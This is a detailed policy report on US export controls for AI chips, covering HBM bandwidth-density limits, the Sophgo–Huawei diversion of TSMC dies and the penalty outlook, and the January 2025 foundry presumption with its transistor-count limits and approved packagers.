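For example, a stack that transfers 800 gigabytes a second and measures 10 millimetres on each side has a density of 800 divided by 100, or 8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is four times the limit. A stack of that size would have to transfer no more than 200 gigabytes a second to fall outside the control. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit, while general-purpose DRAM has much less bandwidth for its size.

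Designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. Halving the example stack's area and bandwidth still leaves its density at 8, so smaller stacks would not avoid the density limit. The control also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if it exceeds that limit. Memory permanently attached to a logic die is still covered if the die acts only as its control interface, so the base die under an HBM stack does not make the stack count as a processor.

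Most HBM comes from outside the United States, and BIS used the existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to control it. The list of 33 exempt countries applies only to equipment. So a bonder shipped from Japan to a Chinese packager may need no US licence, but an HBM stack shipped the same way would need one if it met the advanced computing rule's conditions. A company also needs a licence to send HBM to a Chinese-headquartered company's plant in a third country.

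BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese buyers in China with a presumption of denial. It applies a presumption of approval if the recipient is a foreign company's plant in China, such as an American packager's factory, and has no parent in China or another D:5 country.

### Sending memory to be packaged

BIS created License Exception HBM, in section 740.25, to let memory makers send some HBM to packaging plants without individual licences. BIS's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) says the exception is for "certain less advanced HBM units". The bandwidth density must be less than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so a stack of 100 square millimetres must transfer less than 330 gigabytes a second. The example stack does not qualify because it transfers 800 gigabytes a second, well above the limit.

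Several other conditions apply:

- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a Country Group A:5 country and must not have a parent in China or another D:5 country.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the HBM directly from the exporter, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. It cannot use a distributor.
- The finished chip must stay below the limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b.
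- The packaging cannot take place at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips.

The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* kept the same condition on the exporter's headquarters.

The remaining requirements depend on who owns the packaging site. If it belongs to a company from the United States or a listed partner country, the site must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer. Any other packager, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter counts the HBM units inside them, compares the total with what it sent, and forwards the chips to the designer. A Chinese designer may also use this route if no other restriction prevents it from receiving the memory.

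Suppose a memory maker sends 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packager for chips that use four stacks each. The memory maker should get back 2,500 chips. If it receives only 2,470, which contain 9,880 stacks, then 120 stacks are missing, or 1.2 per cent of the shipment. Anything over 1 per cent is a red flag, and the exporter cannot forward the chips or send more HBM to that packager or designer until it has resolved the discrepancy. If it cannot resolve the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

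A small difference like this does not necessarily mean that anyone stole the memory. Packagers scrap some units, and scrapping a chip because of one bad joint may also waste four good stacks. Losing 30 chips out of 2,500 would be unremarkable for such a difficult process. The count covers only HBM in finished chips, so an exporter using the exception would want the packager to record every failure and preferably return the scrap.

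BIS also issued a temporary general licence for HBM that expires on 31 December 2026. It was meant for foreign companies' plants in China that assemble or test products for customers elsewhere. It also lets HBM go into unrestricted products, such as consumer electronics, for use in any country. However, the text published in December 2024 referred only to a licence requirement that excludes HBM. This was probably a drafting error, because BIS's explanation shows that it intended the licence to cover HBM.

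### Loose, packaged and removable HBM

Loose HBM is the simplest to classify. If a South Korean company wants to send the 800-gigabyte stack to an unlisted Chinese packager, it needs a licence and should expect BIS to refuse. If the stack has a density of 3.0 instead, the company can use the licence exception, provided that it gets the finished chips back and the count matches. Sending even this older memory to SJSemi, a packager on the Entity List, would be a poor choice because the listing creates a separate licence requirement.

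3A090.c does not cover HBM inside a finished processor, as long as processing is the chip's dominant function. The exporter applies the limits for processors instead. For example, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 2,000 and 800 square millimetres of non-planar logic has a performance density of 2.5, so it falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b in the December 2024 version. Adding six HBM stacks next to the logic would not change that result, because memory does not count towards total processing performance or performance density.

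BIS said that the controls on finished chips dealt adequately with the memory inside them. This is reasonable if the main concern is computing power, but less convincing for running language models, where memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. BIS itself wrote that a processor cannot reach its full capability without enough memory capacity and bandwidth. A chip just below the computing limits but with plenty of HBM could still be valuable to a Chinese AI company.

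The rule is harder to apply to HBM that a buyer could remove from a cheap package. A company could put four 800-gigabyte stacks around a small, weak processor and sell the package to a buyer in China who plans to detach the stacks and bond them to a better chip. The rule has no test for how easily a buyer could remove the memory. The exporter would say that the package is a processor and falls below the limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. BIS could answer that processing is not the package's dominant function, particularly if the logic does little or the joints seem designed to be detached.

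Even if BIS won that argument, the package might still fall below the density limit. For memory in a package, the exporter divides bandwidth by the area of the package. The four stacks together transfer 3,200 gigabytes a second. On a substrate measuring 60 by 60 millimetres, the density is 3,200 divided by 3,600, or about 0.9 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is less than half the limit. Each stack would need a licence if exported alone, but read literally, the rule would allow all four to be exported without one on a large enough substrate.

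An exporter that knew the plan would still take a legal risk, because BIS can treat a package designed only to avoid a licence requirement as evasion. Once a Chinese company has removed a stack, the stack is loose HBM again, and passing it to another company in China could require a licence as a transfer within the country, though BIS would have to find out about the transfer to enforce this. Removing the stack is also difficult, because the buyer must separate thousands of tiny solder joints without damaging the memory and then prepare the stack to be bonded again.

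## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, news organisations reported that a research firm had opened a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. The die reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. TSMC may have made almost three million of these dies.

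The chip controls relied on foundries to know what a chip could do and where it would end up. But a foundry often makes only one part of a processor and depends on its customer for the rest of that information. BIS responded in January 2025 by adding Sophgo to the Entity List and introducing a presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled.

### The teardown

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and a year later blocked it from getting chips made with American technology or software. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from the company, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC had already made the Ascend 910, a Huawei AI processor. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* describes it as a package with one compute die, four stacks of HBM and an input/output die, which handles connections to the rest of the computer.

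Huawei followed the Ascend 910 with the 910B, which observers generally believed SMIC made in China. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, in Tom's Hardware, reported on images of the two chips' compute dies, which showed that the 910B had fewer processing cores than the 910, among other differences.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to analyse them, reached a different conclusion about the manufacturer. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported on 22 October 2024 that the firm had found a TSMC-made chip in at least one of Huawei's AI accelerators. The story relied on unnamed sources because TechInsights had not yet published its work. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024, and said it had since examined the newer 910C.

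The evidence that TSMC made the die no longer depends on unnamed sources. Notebookcheck reported that, after the 910C teardown, TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product.

An early, more innocent explanation was that Huawei had used old stock. heise's *Surprise* noted that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and that a laptop it released in late 2023 contained a processor TSMC had made three years earlier. However, leftover dies from the original Ascend 910 could not explain the discovery, because the 910B uses a different design. The reported match with Sophgo's order also suggests later production.

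### What the companies admitted and denied

In April 2025, Claims Journal (2025) carried a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. They also said that the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B.

Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who said that Huawei used companies like Sophgo to order chips on its behalf. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist. That claim is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' analysis of a 910B.

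In its 2024 annual report, TSMC says it told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity or into that entity's product. TSMC names neither the customer nor Huawei. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) cites a Reuters report that TSMC went to the authorities after learning what TechInsights had found.

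TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo. It says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That can be true even if Huawei received the dies, because TSMC's customer was another company. TSMC has not publicly admitted breaking the law. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping to China any chips suitable for AI that were made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes.

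US politicians have since described the case with more certainty than the public evidence supports. In a letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei that ordered the dies as if they were its own products. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), refers to an "intermediary shell entity". Neither letter presents a contract, shipping record or payment showing how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. It is reasonable to infer from the match and from where the dies ended up that Sophgo passed them on, but they could have gone through another company before reaching Huawei.

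### How many dies TSMC made

The earliest estimate was fairly low. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo, its affiliate Bitmain and other established Chinese design firms. They considered this few compared with the tens of thousands they believed SMIC had made for the 910B, but did not explain how they arrived at either number.

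Six months later, in April 2025, their firm, SemiAnalysis, reversed its view. It said that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C, and that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. As evidence, it said that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both processors, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. This makes it unlikely that SMIC was the main supplier of dies for the processors then in circulation, but TSMC's share cannot be calculated without knowing how many samples were examined and where they came from.

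The figure of nearly three million comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute. Reuters quotes him as saying that TSMC made that many chips matching Sophgo's design and that they likely ended up with Huawei, but does not explain how he counted them. His figure is an estimate of production, so the number delivered to Huawei could be lower.

The SemiAnalysis and RAND figures are compatible. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to yield 60 working dies to produce three million. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres, so a yield of 60 is plausible. At that yield, 5,000 wafers, which would fit the 2024 description of "thousands", would produce only 300,000 dies. The price and die size are assumptions, so the calculation can show that the figures are consistent but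 not that they are right.

The congressional letters add little independent evidence. Moolenaar's refers to "millions" of dies and cites SemiAnalysis, while Warren's refers to "potentially millions" and cites Reuters.

A 910B has one compute die, but a 910C is generally understood to have two. Three million dies are therefore enough for at most three million 910Bs or 1.5 million 910Cs. The real number would be lower because some packages fail during assembly, and a failed 910C can waste two good dies. Some reports gave three million as the number of processors rather than dies.

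Each processor also needs HBM. If Huawei used four stacks for every compute die, as in the original 910, three million dies would need 12 million stacks. Notebookcheck reports that the 910C in the teardown had older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. Before 31 December 2024, sending HBM to China did not by itself require a licence. The stockpile of dies therefore sets only an upper limit on how many processors Huawei could build, and how much it still constrains production also depends on memory and packaging.

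### Why TSMC could have missed it

A foundry may never see the finished package. In its annual report, TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final products that contain its chips and who uses them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted part of this argument when it explained its January 2025 rule. It warned that customers could use a separate packager to get around Red Flag 19. Even if the foundry does the packaging itself, its contract may forbid it to analyse confidential design files, and working out a chip's performance from those files is difficult anyway. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090, in which case the red flag gave the foundry no warning.

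The customer's description of a die might be accurate, because dies that each fall below the limits in 3A090 can exceed them once a packager joins them. But this does not explain the 910B, which has only one compute die. If the finished 910B was over the limit because of its total processing performance, the compute die was too, since HBM and an input/output die do not add to that figure. TSMC's lack of information about the package could explain why it did not know about Huawei, but not why it failed to recognise a powerful AI die, unless the customer misrepresented the die's performance and TSMC did not or could not check.

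Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the die for a company based in China, because the design was clearly for AI and someone might divert it to a restricted company. Tom's Hardware and heise went further and argued that nobody could order such a chip without TSMC realising what it was. One clue was that a compute die designed for HBM has contacts for thousands of memory connections. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, so it could compare the new design with an earlier Huawei one. Tom's Hardware mentions an account that TSMC had previously discovered an attempt to have it make the 910B and refused. If that is true, its later failure to recognise the design is harder to excuse.

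The public evidence does not show what TSMC's staff knew. Sophgo may have deceived TSMC, TSMC may have failed to ask obvious questions, or both. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes Sophgo as an established designer, and BIS later said that the companies it listed with Sophgo supplied Chinese public security agencies. An order for AI chips from Sophgo would therefore have looked more normal than one from a shell company with no products.

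The legal case against TSMC may not depend on what it knew about Huawei. According to the Reuters report, US rules restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei and, separately, from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China. If the die was above the limits in force when TSMC shipped it, TSMC needed a licence to supply Sophgo, even if Sophgo intended to keep all the chips. The shipment date matters because BIS changed the performance limits in November 2023, and Moolenaar's letter places the shipments in 2023 and 2024.

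### The January 2025 listings

On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 entities, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Eight of them use Sophgo or Sophon in their main name or an alias. Listing them individually mattered because, at the time, listing a company did not cover its subsidiaries.

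BIS gave the same reasons for all 16. It said they had supported the development of advanced chips that help China develop weapons and surveillance systems, supplied Chinese public security agencies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not say in the notice that Sophgo had diverted TSMC's dies, or which companies, if any, had ordered, shipped or packaged them.

Suppliers need a licence to send the listed companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The companies' Footnote 4 designation extends the requirement to certain foreign-made goods. Goods already on their way on 16 January could still arrive under the old rules until 18 February. Since TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo months earlier, the listing probably affected potential replacement suppliers more than it affected TSMC.

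Some news reports give a total of 27 listings, including the AI developer Zhipu. The law firm Thompson Hine explains that BIS issued two rules at the same time and that the second rule listed the other 11 companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the 16 listings together with its new rule for foundries and packagers. In the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the agency was holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips did not reach restricted companies.

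### The investigation of TSMC

In October 2024, TSMC said it had no indication that it was under investigation. By April 2025 it was cooperating with the Commerce Department, and the two unnamed people told Reuters that it might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. They said the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million in transactions, but no invoices have been published to confirm either figure.

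No charge, penalty or settlement had become public by the end of November 2026. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but this appears to be a mistake, because Moolenaar's August 2026 letter still described the penalty as "potential". The investigation may still be open. BIS usually first sends the company a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond.

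Other cases suggest how much the penalty could vary. Applied Materials, which supplies chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). Bosch was to pay $36 million over sales of motion and pressure sensors and similar devices (Evertiq, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026). The Reuters report also describes BIS's settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate.

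| Company and year of settlement | Restricted customer | Value of shipments | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27 per cent |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | SMIC | About $126 million | Over $252 million | About 200 per cent |
| Bosch, 2026 | Huawei | About $72 million | $36 million | About 50 per cent |

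Applying these percentages to $500 million of wafers would give TSMC a penalty of about $135 million, $1 billion or $250 million respectively. A penalty of $1 billion would be more than three times what Seagate paid. Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated, which normally reduces a penalty. TSMC also went to the authorities, but reportedly only after TechInsights had found the die, and BIS has not said how much credit it would give TSMC for doing so.

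## The January 2025 presumption and the approved packagers

Under the January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foundry or packager that shipped an advanced logic chip had to presume that the chip fell under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful data-centre chips, and needed a licence. The company could overcome this presumption in any one of three ways:

- a designer that BIS had approved or authorized attested that the chip's performance was below the 3A090.a limits;
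- the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attested that the finished package was below a limit on transistors;
- a packager on a US government list packaged the chip and made the same attestation about transistors.

A company therefore did not have to use an approved packager for every chip. That option mattered most to designers that could not qualify as approved or authorized, including every designer based in China.

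Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025, although chips already in transit that day could arrive under the old rules until 3 March. BIS has since amended the rule, and National Law Review reports that the version effective on 19 November 2026 tightens the controls on foundries and packagers. This section describes the conditions as of January 2025.

### Which shipments the presumption covered

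The presumption applied to logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors. BIS uses the same test for advanced-node logic in its controls on Chinese fabs. The test covers the main processors of recent phones and laptops as well as AI chips, but not memory, interposers without transistors, or logic made on older planar processes.

Only foundries and packagers had to make the presumption. A designer or distributor that later exported the finished chip classified it by its performance, as usual. BIS also excluded computers and certain other products that contain chips. As a result, the rule mainly affected shipments from a foundry to a chip's designer or packager.

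The company had to presume both that the chip was powerful and that its designer intended it for data centres. 3A090.a does not cover a chip with a total processing performance below 4,800 if nobody designed or marketed it for data centres, so without the second presumption a customer might have avoided the control by claiming that a modest AI chip was for games consoles.

A company that could not overcome the presumption needed a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. For example, a Taiwanese foundry would have needed one to send dies to a designer in Germany, or to a packager elsewhere in Taiwan, if the dies were subject to the EAR. The rule's original licence table mistakenly exempted 3A090.a chips from the worldwide requirement and applied it to everything else in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the table in February 2025 and explained that shipments of 3A090.a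 chips to which the presumption did not apply still needed a licence only for certain groups of countries, including China.

BIS chose tests that manufacturers could check without relying on the customer's account of the chip's performance. A foundry knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can together work out the number of transistors. BIS said it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

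### Approved and authorized designers

The simplest way to overcome the presumption was a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's total processing performance and performance density were outside 3A090.a. This was enough if the designer was approved or authorized, regardless of the number of transistors.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes this as an option for exports to such a designer, but the regulation depends on who designed the chip, not who receives it. A foundry could therefore send a qualifying designer's dies directly to a packager not on the government's list.

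BIS initially approved 33 designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but the list also includes MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany and Sony of Japan. It also has companies better known for other products, such as Boeing and Tesla, because they design chips too.

Designers that were not on the list could still count as authorized if they met three conditions:

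- They had their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and partners.
- They were not located in Macau or a D:5 country and had no ultimate parent there.
- They agreed to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passed on to BIS.

A Chinese designer could not qualify by setting up a subsidiary in Taiwan, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be in China. Some friendly countries were also outside the eligible groups. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives Israel as an example, though it is discussing the later version of the rule, which uses the same groups.

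Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approval, and its authorization would have ended 180 days after it applied, even if BIS had not yet made a decision. Shortly before 13 April, BIS (2026) postponed the start date to the end of the year.

For each authorized designer, the foundry had to complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are simple checks for a shell company: whether it lacks a website, whether its email address omits the company's domain name, and whether its phone number has a different country code from its address. Others concern ownership, overlaps with the management of restricted companies, and customers who pay more than the market price. A "yes" is a red flag until the foundry resolves it. Legitimate designers would raise some of these flags. For example, one question is whether any company in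 the designer's group has its headquarters in China, so the answer would be "yes" for a Dutch designer with a Chinese sales subsidiary.

The foundry also had to send BIS a quarterly report listing the products and quantities it had sold to each authorized designer. These reports could help BIS notice a little-known designer ordering a surprising number of chips. But the foundry had to report only its sales to the designer, not who the designer's customers were, so a report might show nothing unusual if an apparently genuine designer later passed the chips on. The form was also better suited to exposing a shell company than an established business such as Sophgo.

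Approved designers such as Nvidia also need foundries to make chips that exceed the limits. They cannot truthfully attest that these chips fall outside 3A090.a, so the foundry has to treat them as controlled. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing allowed foundries to send such chips to private companies for development, production or storage, provided that the recipients were outside Macau and the D:5 countries and had no headquarters or ultimate parent there. For 3A090.a chips, the January rule limited the exception to designs from approved or authorized designers. A foundry could therefore send Nvidia's dies to a Taiwanese packager without an individual licence, even if the packager was not on the approved list.

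### The transistor limits

If the designer did not qualify, the foundry or an approved packager had to attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. The limit on that number depended on the year of shipment and whether the package contained HBM.

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from 31 January) and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
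| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

Both the preamble and the regulation set the 35-billion limit for shipments completed in 2027 and the 40-billion limit for those completed in 2029 or later, leaving out 2028. Read literally, the rule would have let a company use its attestation to ship a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM in December 2027 and from January 2029, but not in 2028. BIS probably intended the 35-billion limit to last until the end of 2028, but it reprinted the text in its February 2025 correction without closing the gap. A cautious company would therefore have planned to use the 30-billion limit for 2028 or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

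The wording can also be read in two ways. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the foundry must attest to two facts, and can establish the first by showing either that the count is below 30 billion or that the package has no HBM. On that reading, a package without HBM would not have had to meet the 30-billion limit even in 2025 or 2026, when the text set no other limit. The lettering of the clauses supports a stricter reading, in which either the count had to be below 30 billion, or the package had to contain no HBM and have a count below the higher limit for that year.

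Another paragraph reverses the comparison. Under its wording, companies must presume that a chip is controlled if the package's transistor count is "below" the limits, whereas the word in the preamble is "exceeding". Read literally, the paragraph would contradict the rest of the note, because the same low count would both create and overcome the presumption. BIS reprinted this mistake too.

### Counting the transistors

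The rule calls the total the aggregated approximated transistor count. For each advanced logic die, a company multiplies the area by the transistor density of the process, and then adds the results:

Total count = (density of die 1 × area of die 1) + (density of die 2 × area of die 2) + …

Density here means the number of transistors the process can fit on a square millimetre, not the number the designer used. BIS does not publish a table of densities, so the following examples assume 91 million transistors per square millimetre for a 7-nanometre process and 29 million for a 16-nanometre one.

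| Advanced logic dies in the package | Calculation | Total count | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7 nm die of 300 mm² | 91 million × 300 | 27.3 billion | Yes |
| Two 7 nm dies of 300 mm² each | 91 million × 600 | 54.6 billion | No |
| One 16 nm die of 800 mm² | 29 million × 800 | 23.2 billion | Yes |
| Two 16 nm dies of 800 mm² each | 29 million × 1,600 | 46.4 billion | No |
| One 7 nm die of 300 mm² and one 16 nm die of 200 mm² | 27.3 billion + 5.8 billion | 33.1 billion | No |

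At these densities, a single 7-nanometre die reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres. The die in the Sophgo case, assumed earlier to be 600 square millimetres, would have about 55 billion. A single 16-nanometre die would have to be larger than 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit. That is more than a lithography machine can expose at once, so a designer using that process could exceed the limit only by combining dies.

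The last example in the table shows why the company has to consider every die. The smaller die might only handle connections to the rest of the computer, but it counts because of the process used to make it. If it were made with an older planar process, the total would fall to 27.3 billion and the package would pass. The original package would also pass in 2027 if it had no HBM, because the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion that year. HBM does not add to the total, which covers only logic.

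As newer processes fit more transistors on each square millimetre, the limits would affect more chips that have little to do with AI. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of only 150 square millimetres would reach 30 billion. This may be why BIS planned to raise the limits for packages without HBM, although it did not explain the increases.

Multiplying by the maximum density usually overstates the count, because designers rarely fill a whole die so tightly. BIS acknowledged that the overcount might be large. For borderline cases, it let companies use design software to count the transistors in the GDS file, which contains the layout of each layer of the die. The two 7-nanometre dies in the table could pass if they contained fewer than 30 billion transistors altogether, an average of less than 50 million per square millimetre, about 55 per cent of the assumed maximum.

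This second method needs data that a packager may not have, and even the first depends on information from the foundry. Small differences in density matter near the limit. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 325 square millimetres has a count of 29.6 billion, but at 95 million it has 30.9 billion. If a foundry offers versions of a process with different densities, it needs to tell the packager which one applies.

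A low transistor count also did not prove that a chip was outside 3A090. Suppose a 7-nanometre data-centre die measures 280 square millimetres and has a total processing performance of 1,700. It has about 25.5 billion transistors, but its performance density is 6.07, so it meets the limits for 3A090.a. The attestation would remove the presumption, but the regulation does not provide for it to change the classification of a chip that meets the performance limits. A slower die might fall under 3A090.b, to which the presumption does not apply, and still need a licence for China. BIS considered it very unlikely that a package below the transistor limits would be an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for large training processors, but less certain for smaller chips if the buyer plans to link many of them together.

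### The approved packagers

BIS put 24 companies on its first list of approved packagers.

| Main base | Companies |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
| Elsewhere | Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil), KESM (Malaysia), Shinko (Japan) |

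The list includes foundries as well as traditional packagers, so one foundry could make a die and another could package it. For instance, TSMC could have packaged a die from a smaller foundry and, as an approved packager, attested to the transistor count.

To compile the list, BIS looked for companies that already assembled, tested or packaged advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It then vetted each one with other government agencies. The criteria included the company's record of complying with export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its ownership and the nature of its trade in chips. BIS said it relied on public and other information available to the government. It did not mention inspecting the companies' plants before listing them.

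Other packagers could apply by email through BIS's procedure for advisory opinions. An applicant had to describe its ownership and any links to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expected to handle and explain how it would keep records. It also had to sign a promise to comply and agree to visits by US officials. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several government agencies, decided each application and could call for a site visit first. A rejected company could apply again and faced no new licence requirement.

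More companies could apply under the regulation than the preamble describes. The preamble refers to packagers planning to work for approved designers on chips above the 3A090.a limits. The regulation allows any company to apply if it has designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or has credible plans to do so. A packager that handled only phone processors would thus have been eligible under the regulation.

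Approval was open-ended, but BIS could suspend or revoke it. A listed company had to report any important change to the information it had provided, and to request an amended listing if control of the company changed.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country were ineligible for either list. BIS reasoned that they might face significant pressure to give foundries false information to obtain restricted chips. The rule excluded JCET and the other large Chinese packagers, whatever their individual records. A plant in Singapore would not have made them eligible, because the company owning it would still have a Chinese parent.

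Under the rule, foundries could still make advanced logic chips for Chinese designers. For example, a Chinese company could order a 7-nanometre car processor and have an approved packager attest that the package contained 15 billion transistors. If no other restriction applied, the foundry could then supply the chip without a licence. The designer had less control over who packaged its chips, and any Chinese packager it had been using lost the work.

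### A plant in China, a false attestation and a repackaged chip

Under the rule's wording, the attestation would be valid wherever Amkor, an approved packager, packaged such a processor, even at a plant in China. The rule explicitly excluded China when a foundry packaged its own chips, but it set no such limit for approved packagers. Its bar on Chinese companies depended on where a company had its headquarters, not where its plant was.

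But the plant might belong to a local subsidiary, and the rule did not say whether approving a parent also approved its subsidiaries. SIA, the American chip industry's main trade group, asked BIS in *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) to treat all subsidiaries of an approved packager as approved. Failing that, it asked BIS to accept an attestation from the parent when the packaging site was in a D:5 country. SIA warned that foreign packagers would otherwise take business from the subsidiaries of American ones.

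The list gives some support to SIA's position. Its entry for ASE names the group's holding company, ASE Technology Holding, but not the group's large packaging subsidiary, SPIL. If approval covered only the named company, the entry would have very little effect.

BIS's reasons for excluding Chinese companies, however, also apply to foreign-owned plants in China. The Chinese authorities could pressure local managers even if the owner is American, and a dishonest employee would have physical access to the dies. The difference between the provisions is also odd because some foundries are on the packager list. TSMC could not use packaging done in China to overcome the presumption as a foundry, but apparently could as an approved packager. A careful foundry would have obtained an attestation from the listed parent and asked BIS whether that was enough.

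An attestation could also be false. An approved packager might tell a foundry that each package will contain one 7-nanometre die of 300 square millimetres, for a count of 27.3 billion transistors, and then put in two. The attestation would appear to overcome the presumption. But if the finished package reached the performance limits in 3A090.a, it would still be a controlled chip, and a foundry that knew about the second die could not safely rely on the attestation. The rule did not specify how BIS would treat a foundry that had relied on a false attestation in good faith.

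The foundry might notice the deception by comparing quantities. If it shipped 20,000 dies for single-die packages, the packager should produce nearly 20,000 packages. A total close to 10,000 would be hard to explain by failed assemblies alone. The December 2024 licence exception for HBM requires a similar comparison for the memory in finished chips, but the January rule did not include one for logic dies. The rule relied mainly on the packager's wish to stay on the list and on BIS's power to inspect the packager and remove it.

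A false datasheet from a designer would be harder to catch because no transistor count was required. If an authorized designer said that its 600-square-millimetre, 7-nanometre die was below the performance limits, the foundry could rely on that statement, even though the die was almost twice the size that would reach 30 billion transistors. The greatest risk was a front company that was based in an eligible country and had a hidden Chinese owner. It could act as an authorized designer without BIS approval as long as the foundry's checks did not uncover the owner. BIS would have reduced this risk by making all such designers apply for approval in 2026.

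The rule had less effect once a chip was finished. A foundry might correctly attest that a package contains one die with 27.3 billion transistors, and ship it to a customer. If the customer later removes the dies from two such packages and joins them on an interposer, the new package has 54.6 billion transistors. The foundry's attestation was true when it was made, and the foundry would not be at fault unless it knew of the plan.

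A company that repackages chips for others would have to apply the presumption again. An unapproved packager could not overcome it with its own attestation. But if that packager was in China and delivered the new chip to a Chinese customer, BIS would have to discover the transfer before it could enforce the rule. The presumption would not apply to a customer that repackaged chips only for itself, because it would not be a packager under the rule.

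Repackaging finished chips at scale would be difficult for the same reasons as removing HBM from a package. A buyer could more easily connect intact packages on a circuit board. The transistor limit did not restrict this because it applied to each package separately.

### Industry's objections

SIA concentrated on exemptions and unclear wording, and did not ask BIS to withdraw the presumption. Its members include American companies that account for more than 99 per cent of US chip revenue, and many of those companies were already approved designers or packagers.

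SIA's most persuasive objection concerned timing. If the designer was neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needed an attestation from an approved packager before sending that packager the dies. But the packager had to attest to the transistor count of the final package, which did not exist yet. It could only describe the planned package, and it needed technical details from the foundry to do so. SIA proposed letting foundries ship dies to an approved packager without an attestation.

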